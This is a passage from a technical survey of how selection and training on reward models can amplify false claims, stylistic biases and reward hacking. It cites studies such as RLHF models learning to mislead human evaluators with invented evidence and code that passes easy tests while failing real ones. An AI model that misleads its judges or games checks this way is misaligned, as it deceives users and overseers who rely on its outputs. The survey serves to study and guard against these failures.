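The large negative number in the first row is probably weak evidence about falsehood, because that set includes very small models, with as few as half a billion parameters, which get facts wrong and also argue badly. In the second and third rows, the data cannot rule out that false claims persuade as well as true ones. So the regression gives no sign that falsehood has an advantage, but it doesn't establish that falsehood has no effect. The experimenters did not run the cleanest test, which would be to randomise whether a claim is true while keeping everything else the same.

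Fine-tuning provides further evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on falsehood. The team also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and left persuasion almost unchanged. The accuracy gain may have come from the choice of examples, which excluded conversations with most of the smaller models. When the team combined this fine-tuning with selection, the models were more persuasive than the originals and about as persuasive as with selection alone. If the two effects on accuracy add, the combined models were also around 2.7 points more accurate than the originals.

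### Why selection amplifies a by-product

It may seem that selection should leave falsehood alone if falsehood doesn't help to persuade. But selection responds to correlation, whatever the reason for it. Suppose that a reply contains $A$ accurate claims and $F$ false ones, and that its reward is

$$r = aA + fF$$

where $a$ and $f$ are the values of one more claim of each kind. By the covariance result, a weak tilt changes the average number of false claims by about

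$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F, r) = \beta\left[\,a\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, F) + f\,\mathrm{Var}(F)\,\right]$$

The term with $f$ is the part caused by the persuasiveness of false claims themselves. The term with $a$ is the by-product, and it is positive whenever replies with more accurate claims also tend to contain more false ones. If the reward follows the third experiment's estimates, $f$ is close to zero, so the $f$ term nearly vanishes but the $a$ term remains. The number of false claims can rise even if $f$ is somewhat negative, meaning that each false claim makes a reply slightly less persuasive.

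The number of false claims can rise without lowering the share of claims that are true. That share falls only if the additional claims are less accurate than the ones the model would have made anyway. The figures for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o suggest that they were. When told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. With counts of exactly 25 and 10, false claims rise from about 2 to 9.5 and accurate ones from about 8 to 15.5, so roughly half of the 15 additional claims were false. The model apparently kept making claims after it ran low on relevant facts.

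Stronger selection for persuasiveness increases the number of false claims further. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the language model, strategy, training and personal information involved. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were false instead of 16%. Their persuasive effect was 69% larger than average, but they contained more than seven times as many false claims, nearly seven per conversation instead of about one.

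### Training on approval

Most developers reward approval, meaning that a person judged an answer good or correct, rather than persuasion itself. An approval reward can still favour persuasive falsehoods if the judges can't always tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. The best-known experiment on this used training instead of selection. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models with PPO on two tasks and measured how often people approved their wrong answers before and after training.

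In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two possible answers and arguing for it. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The evaluators, 10 programming students, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

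The experiment used two rewards for the reading task and one for programming. The reading rewards were both reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers with arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so the reward was passing a problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a couple of simple tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49).

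| Training reward | Change in approval, all answers (points) | Approval of wrong answers | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments (reading) | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences (reading) | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two easy tests (programming) | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. These figures come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Carelessness can't explain it either, since evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers.

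The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the models' outputs. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and backed its answers with plausible statistics or selective quotations. In programming, the trained model's code was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one case, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

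As a check, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The models did become more accurate, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the cause was the gap between approval and correctness rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment has limits. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were already old in 2024. There were few programming evaluators, and the result for that group is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The programming reward also nearly guarantees the outcome, because a model trained to pass easy tests will win evaluators' approval if they judge programs by easy tests. The two reading rewards are better evidence because they came from human judgments. The judges for one of them had no time limit, so hurried labeling can't be the whole explanation.

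### Would selection have done the same?

Training can teach a model to write arguments that it would almost never have produced before, and the new habits then appear in every answer. Selection can only choose from what the original model writes, so it would have needed some of those answers to be wrong but convincing. The original models already wrote plenty of these, since evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of their wrong answers.

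A rough calculation suggests that a perfect selector choosing between two answers could raise approval of wrong answers about as much as training did. Suppose that an evaluator would approve any given wrong answer from the original reading model with probability 0.41. If a selector predicted approval perfectly and picked the better of two such answers, the evaluator would approve it with probability $1 - 0.59^2$, or 65%. The same calculation gives 72% for the second reading model and 50% for programming. The actual rates after training were 65%, 70% and 48%. Real reward models predict approval imperfectly, and some wrong answers are hard to defend however many attempts the model makes, so matching the effect of training would take more than two answers in practice, but not hundreds.

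However, two random draws may include a correct answer, and a reward model that recognises correct answers would tend to pick it. The calculation applies when every candidate is wrong or when the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues ran the closest real test. Their preference model often failed to pick a truthful response on the hardest misconceptions, but the candidates came from a base model instructed to argue for the falsehood.

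### Persuasion rewards and approval rewards

The two experiments cover different rewards and different kinds of falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded changes of opinion and instructed their base models to persuade. The models argued for political opinions, which are seldom simply true or false, so the falsehoods were in the supporting claims. Wen and colleagues rewarded approval or a stand-in for it, and the falsehood was the answer itself. Their reading task required an argument, but the programming model had no instructions to convince anyone.

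There is some evidence that both rewards favour similar responses. In the open models' conversations, selecting for persuasion also raised participants' ratings of how much they had learned, the sort of judgment that an approval reward imitates. A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o is also suggestive. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Both differences are larger than any that deliberate selection for persuasion produced in the same study. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show whether an approval reward was responsible.

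Approval and persuasion rewards differ mainly in whether a better reward model would reduce false claims. An approval reward is a proxy for quality, so its preference for convincing errors is a mistake that better-informed judges could partly correct. A persuasion reward is meant to measure changes of opinion, so even a perfect reward model would not measure whether a claim was true. Improving the reward model would make the outputs more persuasive without removing the false claims, unless the developer also scored the claims for accuracy.

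## Can bad content win approval through its style?

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training on approval improved how the model presented wrong answers but hardly improved its accuracy. Reward models also respond to simpler features of presentation, such as length, bold text and bulleted lists. Rewarding lists is harmless in itself, but it becomes a safety problem if it lets false or dangerous content score well, or if a base model's harmful responses happen to be its better-written ones.

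### Why format is easy to select on

Tilting can only exploit differences between the base model's responses to the same prompt. A weak tilt raises the mean reward by about $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)$. If the reward is a sum of independent parts, each part contributes to the rise in proportion to its own variance. So a feature's effect depends on both how many points the reward model gives it and how much it varies between samples.

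Suppose a reward model gives two points for a correct answer and half a point for a list, and the base model uses a list half the time. If the base model gets a question right half the time, lists account for only 6% of the gain in reward. If it gets the question right 98% of the time, they account for 44%. If it is always right or always wrong, they account for all of the gain, even though a correct answer earns four times as much reward as a list.

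On many prompts, samples from one model probably differ more in format than in correctness. If the model has learned a fact, its samples will usually all state it correctly, and if it hasn't, they will usually all get it wrong. In both cases, some samples may use a list while others don't. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about training. They expect a model to gain reward more easily by changing its format than by improving its content.

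On questions that the base model always gets wrong, accuracy is already zero, so selecting for format can only make the errors look more professional.

### Bold text and lists

To measure format preferences, Zhang and colleagues collected responses that contained a pattern such as bold text, removed the pattern, and had preference models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern. A neutral judge would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

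| Preference model | Chooses bold | Chooses list | Chooses emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |

All four models reward bold text, but they differ on other formatting. ArmoRM neither rewards nor penalises lists, and FsfairX strongly penalises emojis. A developer who tests one kind of formatting therefore learns little about the others.

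People seem to have milder versions of these preferences. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones. On a different benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of formatting, because the two responses in a pair usually come from different models, and stronger models may use more bold text.

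A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset of about 72,000 pairs, then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. Adding roughly 500 list pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The filtering probably made this easier, since the added pairs were the reward model's only direct evidence about formatting. In ordinary data, those 500 pairs would be mixed with thousands of others.

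The team then used these reward models for best-of-N sampling from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, with up to 256 candidates per prompt. Bold text and lists became more common as $N$ grew under all four reward models, including one trained without any added pairs. With the reward model trained to favour both patterns, the share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

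These increases are modest for so many candidates. The same reward model had scored the bold version higher in 83% of matched pairs and the list version higher in 80%. The prompt may largely determine the format, so that a request for a recipe produces a list in nearly every sample. Or other differences between the candidates may have affected the score more. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but either would make format harder to select on than the argument from variance suggests.

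Training increased the use of bold text much more than choosing the best of 16 responses could have. The original Llama 3 model used bold text in 0.37% of responses, so choosing the best of 16 could have raised the share to at most 6%. PPO raised it to 22.7%, and repeated rounds of DPO raised it to 26.9%.

### Do people share these preferences?

A reward model that favours lists because readers like lists is doing its job. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared reward models with people on the same pairs of responses. They studied five biases:

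- length: more words without more substance;
- structure: lists in place of ordinary prose;
- jargon: technical terms that the answer does not need;
- sycophancy: excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness: many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on an earlier version of the Skywork preference data. People judged about 100 pairs for each bias, with three votes per pair.

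| Bias | Reward models choose the biased version | People choose the biased version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Sycophancy | somewhat less often than people | about 50% |

The reward models' strongest preference was for structure, which people also prefer. They favored sycophantic responses slightly less than people did, although prompted language model judges chose the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time. The reward models differed from people mainly in their preferences on length, vagueness and jargon.

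Jargon is a different kind of failure from the other two, because the reward models did not favour it. They chose it slightly less than half the time. But people rejected it in four cases out of five, and the reward models failed to learn this. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Choices unrelated to the human ones would have produced about 49% disagreement, so the scores on these pairs carried essentially no information about what people wanted.

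Vagueness is probably the most harmful of the five, but the evidence on it is the weakest. A vague answer can hide that the model doesn't know something, which a hedge would reveal, and it makes few claims that anyone could check. The questions were about research on language processing, and the researchers judged these pairs themselves because the subject needed expertise. In the example they print, the vague answer also has several short headings, while the specific one is in prose. The same reward models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, so the headings may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

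Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across the five biases, the presence of the feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models seem to have learned fairly strong preferences from mild regularities in the data.

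### Length bias in both directions

Length is the oldest known stylistic bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces it from the first use of human feedback on language models to current reward models. Developers have curated their data to reduce it, and Fein and colleagues found that some have overcorrected.

For each grade-school math problem in the test, a Llama model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

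| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. Its high score on padded solutions only reflects a preference for long ones. The four newer models could tell the difference, but they chose the short incorrect solution more often when the correct one was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. Some of this may be a fair penalty for bad writing, because a small model wrote the padding and may have introduced mistakes, but a padded correct solution is still more useful than a concise incorrect one.

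The direction of length bias in newer reward models depends on the task and on what the extra words contain, so these models do not penalize length in general. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length among 64 responses to the same general request, which is the comparison that best-of-N makes. The correlation was between +0.07 and +0.13 for the three Skywork models, +0.17 for DeBERTa and −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. On mathematics problems, it was close to zero for all four newer models.

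These correlations are also weaker within a single prompt than in the usual pooled statistics. When the team pooled the responses to all the general requests, the average size of the correlation was 0.32, but within prompts it was only 0.10. Much of the pooled figure must come from differences between prompts, which a tilt cannot exploit. Still, even a small correlation can have a noticeable effect under strong selection. If rewards and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, the best of 64 responses scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.13 between them makes the selected response about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average.

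### Resemblance to particular models' writing

Fein and colleagues also report a style preference that can't be detected by simple counting. They took 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real user prompts and computed each response's length-adjusted probability under ten other models. They then compared each model's figure with the median of the rest. A response that is unusually probable under one model presumably resembles that model's own writing. Finally, they correlated this resemblance with the scores of the five reward models.

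The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the strongest were between 0.2 and 0.4. These correspond to about 1% and 4–16% of the variation in reward ranks, respectively. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. DeBERTa gave lower scores to text that resembled the output of Gemma-2-9B (−0.23).

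These figures offer little support for the idea that reward models favour the language model they were built from. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which starts from Llama 3.1, has a correlation of 0.11 with that model's style and 0.27 with Qwen2.5-7B's. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B has a slightly negative correlation with the style of its own starting model. The measure does not control for quality, so a shared preference for text like Qwen2.5-7B's could also mean that such text is better.

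For tilting, this bias matters mainly when the candidates come from several models. Samples from a single base model all resemble that model to some degree, so differences in style affect their rewards less.

### When the reward model is indifferent to the harm

Optimizing for a reward that favors good writing can make other harmful traits more common, just as favoring persuasive detail can make false claims more common. This can happen even if the trait itself has no effect on the reward, as long as the base model's better-written responses show it more often than its other responses.

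Suppose the reward depends only on the quality of the writing, which is either good or plain. Let $W$ be the share of well-written responses under the base model and $W_\beta$ their share after tilting. Let $q_1$ be the frequency of the trait among well-written responses and $q_0$ its frequency among plain ones. Tilting multiplies the probability of every response with the same score by the same factor, so it leaves $q_1$ and $q_0$ unchanged and alters only the mix of the two groups. The trait's overall frequency therefore changes by exactly

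$$p_\beta - p = (q_1 - q_0)(W_\beta - W)$$

Tilting always increases the share of well-written responses, so the trait spreads whenever $q_1$ is greater than $q_0$.

Suppose people ask a base model why they are always tired, and some of its answers recommend an unproven supplement. The model writes well 40% of the time. The supplement appears in 30% of the well-written answers and 5% of the plain ones, or 15% overall. The reward model gives one point for good writing. In the last column, it also subtracts 0.2 points for recommending the supplement.

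| Tilt strength β | Well written (indifferent reward model) | Supplement (indifferent reward model) | Supplement (0.2-point penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 64% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.8% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 97% | 29.3% | 15.7% |

When the reward model is indifferent to the trait, the trait's rate nearly doubles but can't exceed 30%, its frequency among well-written answers. Best-of-N nearly reaches that limit with eight draws, at 29.6%.

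As with false claims, a small penalty does not prevent the spread. In the example, 80% of the answers that recommend the supplement are well written, compared with 33% of the others. This gives them an average lead of 0.47 points, so a weak tilt makes them more common unless the penalty exceeds 0.47. A strong enough tilt reverses the rise, because the highest-scoring answers are well written and don't mention the supplement. With a penalty of 0.2 points, recommendations of the supplement fall below their original rate only at tilts somewhat stronger than $\beta = 4$.

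In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) confirmed the effect in experiments where best-of-N made an unwanted trait more common, even under reward models that did not favour it, as long as the trait came with better responses.

Matched pairs cannot reveal this problem. If Zhang's or Bharadwaj's method compared two answers that differed only in the supplement, a reward model whose score doesn't depend on the supplement would rate them equally and pass the test. Such pairs measure only what the trait itself adds to the score. To predict the effect of tilting, a developer has to score the base model's natural responses.

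Nor would a more accurate measure of writing quality help, because the reward model in the example already measures it perfectly.

It is much less clear how often harm and good writing go together in real base models. Some links are plausible, such as the one between detail and false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A refusal is also often shorter and plainer than a full answer to a dangerous request. But harm can also go with bad writing. If a model's errors mostly occur in its confused and badly written answers, $q_1$ is smaller than $q_0$, and rewarding good writing reduces those errors. Hahm and colleagues call it an open question whether the harmful kind of link arises in ordinary training.

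### How often does style carry errors through?

Most of the effects above are style drift, in which responses become longer or contain more bold text while their content stays much the same. This can be annoying, and it makes a model look better on benchmarks than it is, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the world. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred the worse of two answers once that answer had bold text or a list, but neither reversal promoted a falsehood. One was a trigonometry problem that both answers had solved correctly, and the other asked what the last word spoken at the end of the world would be.

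The most direct evidence that style can lead a reward model to prefer a wrong response comes from *RM-Bench* (2024). The benchmark takes a right and a wrong response to the same prompt and writes each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. In three of the nine resulting pairings, called "hard", the right response has the plainer style (*AdaJudge*, 2026). A reward model that always favored the more elaborate style would get every hard pairing wrong, while choosing at random would get half of them right. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best had difficulty beating chance on the hard pairings.

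That is a serious failure, but the test forces a conflict between style and correctness. A language model rewrote the responses so that each wrong one had an elaborate version and each right one a plain version. A real base model may seldom produce such a pair for the same prompt. The reward models are also from 2024 or earlier. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, the overall score combines chat, code, mathematics and safety, so it does not show how often an elaborate harmful answer beats a plain refusal. The newer models in Malik and colleagues' tests usually recognised harmful compliance, which suggests that style seldom hides it from them completely.

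Style and falsehood can also be hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists invented supporting details among the features that reward models favour. An invented detail is false but makes an answer look thorough, so a reward model that favours thoroughness will reward it unless the model can check the fact. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty as features that may raise one reward model's scores. It drew these from only 50 pairs of responses, so they are tentative.

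There is less evidence about selected outputs, but what exists is fairly reassuring. Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, then repeated the selection after removing the length signal from the scores. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4% for DeBERTa but changed by at most 0.2 percentage points for the four newer reward models, so their length bias barely reduced accuracy in this setting. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because these reward models are fairly good at recognising correct solutions and their scores hardly correlate with length there.

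A more realistic test would use natural responses on subjects where errors are hard to see. *BiasReducer* (2026) comes closer to this by collecting real user votes on pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the user preferred the shorter one. None of the text was rewritten, so the pairs show the conflicts that reward models encounter in practice. But the votes only record which answer users liked, so they can't be used to measure how many falsehoods win approval because of their style.

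## What changes when the tilt is strong, and does the sampling method matter?

In the supplement example, a small penalty failed to stop the harm under a weak tilt but reduced it under a very strong one. A strong tilt can also increase harm that a weak tilt would reduce. A weak tilt favors groups of outputs with a high average reward, while a strong tilt mostly favors groups that contain the highest-scoring outputs. Harmful outputs that score poorly on average can therefore become common under a strong tilt if their scores vary widely enough.

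### How spread overtakes the mean

Suppose that rewards follow a normal distribution within each group, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ for harmful outputs and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ for harmless ones. The average of $e^{\beta r}$ over a normal distribution is $e^{\beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. By the odds formula given earlier, the tilt then changes the log-odds of harm by

$$\beta(\mu_1 - \mu_0) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2\right)$$

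The first term is proportional to $\beta$ and the second to $\beta^2$, so any difference in variance eventually outweighs the difference in means as $\beta$ grows.

For example, let harmful outputs score one point lower on average but have a variance of 2, compared with 1 for harmless outputs. The change in log-odds is $-\beta + \beta^2/2$. With a base rate of 10%, this gives:

| Tilt strength β | Change in log-odds of harm | Harm rate | Mean reward, harmful outputs | Mean reward, harmless outputs |
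|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | +1.5 | 33% | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | +4 | 86% | 7 | 4 |

The harm rate falls until $\beta = 1$, returns to its base value at $\beta = 2$ and rises steeply after that. The last two columns show why. When a group's rewards are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, tilting raises their mean by $\beta\sigma^2$, so the harmful group's mean rises twice as fast as the harmless group's. It catches up at $\beta = 1$, and from then on the harmful group's share of the outputs grows. If the harmful group's variance were 1.1 instead of 2, the harm rate would keep falling until $\beta = 10$.

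Harmful outputs might well have a wider spread of rewards than harmless ones, because they often include both outputs that a reward model scores low, such as abuse, and outputs that it scores high, such as flattering falsehoods. Together, these have a low mean reward and a high variance. A reward model may also score claims more erratically when it cannot check them.

Harmless outputs can also have the wider spread of scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 and occasionally much more. If one correction in twenty scores 5, a weak tilt makes agreement more common, but a tilt of $\beta \approx 0.55$ or more makes it less common than in the base model. They also plot real scores for three randomly chosen prompts, and the distributions are skewed to varying degrees. A developer can't assume that the formula for normally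 distributed scores holds, or know in advance which group has the longer upper tail.

The bottom rows of the table describe the exact tilted distribution, which would be hard to reach by sampling. At $\beta = 3$ the average harmful output scores 5, and the base model produces a harmful output scoring that high about once in 900,000 draws. At $\beta = 4$ the average is 7, and the base model produces a harmful output scoring that high about once in 1.3 billion draws. Real scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that far into the tail.

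### The same example under best-of-N

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same problem for best-of-N, where success depends on whether the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one draw to two makes a correct selection more likely if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many draws, only the upper tails matter, and if rewards are normally distributed, the selected response comes from the group with the larger variance.

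In the example above, a harmless output outscores a harmful one 72% of the time. The reward model would score reasonably well on a benchmark of paired comparisons, but best-of-N would still return almost only harmful outputs if $N$ were large enough.

For the point where the contest turns, Yano and colleagues derive a rough scale of

$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2}{2(\sigma_1 - \sigma_0)^2}\right)$$

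With the numbers above, this is about 18 draws, which is much too early. The formula puts the best of 18 normal scores 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the true average is 1.8. Calculated directly, the harm rate is about 5.5% at 10 draws, 8% at 64, 10% at 175 and 16% at 1,000. A developer who tested up to 64 draws would find less harm than in the base model and have little reason to expect the later rise.

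Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to a prompt's reward scores and treats the answers in the one with the higher mean as correct. If flattering falsehoods form the higher-scoring cluster, the rule will treat them as correct.

### Where true reward peaks

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study average true reward as selection strengthens. Let $u$ be a response's proxy reward expressed as a percentile between 0 and 1, and let $t(u)$ be the average true reward at that percentile. They describe four patterns, which depend on the slope of $t$ at the two ends:

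| Slope of true reward at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores | Average true reward as selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Rises throughout |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Down | Down | Falls throughout |

The second row is the familiar form of reward hacking. An invented case shows how little of the ranking has to be wrong. Let $t(u) = u - u^{99}$, so that true reward matches the percentile closely except in the top few percent, where it drops to zero. Over the base model's outputs, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.97. Under best-of-N, average true reward is

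$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{N+99}$$

which starts at 0.49 for one draw, peaks at 0.82 with 10 draws, is back at 0.49 by 99 draws and falls to 0.09 at 1,000.

Average true reward can have more than one turning point as selection gets stronger, although Khalaf and colleagues state that there is at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose that responses are good if they rank between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top millionth, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N returns a good response 93% of the time with six draws, 0.1% with a thousand, and nearly always with ten million. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can have no more turning points than $t$ itself. If true reward rises and then falls only once along the ranking, there is a single peak to find.

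At the peak, a little more selection neither helps nor hurts. For a tilt, the covariance rule given earlier implies that true and proxy reward are no longer correlated in the sampler's current outputs at that point, even if they remain strongly correlated in the base model's outputs.

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, searches for that point. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores may come from a stronger judge that is impractical to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and calculates how average true reward would change with the setting, which is $N$ for best-of-N or $\beta$ for a soft version. It then solves numerically for the setting at which the rate of change is zero. After calibration, the sampler runs without the true scores.

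In one experiment, the team took 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward at the top of the ranking. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onward. In a more natural experiment, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, AlpacaRM, which served as the true reward. With some of these proxies, true reward peaked as the tilt increased, and tuning found the peak. When a proxy conflicted with AlpacaRM from the start, not tilting at all worked best.

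HedgeTune depends on the quality of its true scores, which come from AlpacaRM, itself a reward model trained on human preferences. If AlpacaRM scores flattery as highly as the proxy does, HedgeTune's chosen setting will select for flattery. HedgeTune also picks one setting for a whole set of prompts, so the setting can be right on average but too strong for the minority of prompts where agreeing with the user scores higher than telling the truth.

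### When a few errors are enormous

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty targets the tilted distribution, and developers often rely on the penalty to limit reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely. The paper models proxy reward as true reward plus an error, and the result depends on whether that error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$.

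The proof constructs a policy that occasionally produces outputs with very high scores. Suppose a score above $t$ has probability $t^{-3}$ under the base model. A policy that raises the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains about 15 points of mean reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs also gains about 15 points, but its divergence is only 0.002. With still higher scores reached more rarely, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward for almost no penalty. If the high scores come from errors, true reward doesn't change. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the first of these policies would have a divergence of about 10, so the penalty would discourage it.

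If the reward has a heavy tail, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is infinite at every positive $\beta$, so the exact tilted distribution does not exist. In practice it does exist, because real models write text of limited length and reward models give finite scores, but a few extreme outputs could dominate it.

In theory, when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, relaxing the penalty raises true reward without limit, provided that true reward has no upper limit. But independence is a demanding condition. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues describe light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality but vary only among middling responses. Selecting ever higher scores then yields average quality no better than the starting point, because the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors.

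Gui and colleagues study normally distributed errors whose spread depends on quality. As $N$ grows, the quality of the best-of-N output converges to the level where the errors vary most. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, quality eventually declined even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Such errors could also favour fabrication if reward models are least consistent when scoring claims they cannot check.

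### What the measured tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on random token strings looked close to normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on text written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous because of one outlier.

They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own outputs, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13, which is very little reward for so much divergence. Both tests measured the reward rather than its error, but the reward is unlikely to be light-tailed if the error, which is part of it, is heavy-tailed.

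Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer Skywork reward model on answers to competition mathematics questions. The scores overall were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% closely followed a normal curve. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes that tails vary between prompts. It estimates the tail's shape for each prompt from the highest candidate scores, and uses that estimate to decide how cautiously to select. This estimate is hard to get right, because a handful of top scores is noisy and a larger set includes responses outside the tail.

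Gui and colleagues examined correctness directly, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks. They found few cases where the top-ranked responses were worse than average, all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models produced a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer, with accuracy peaking at 4 draws and ending six percentage points lower at 256.

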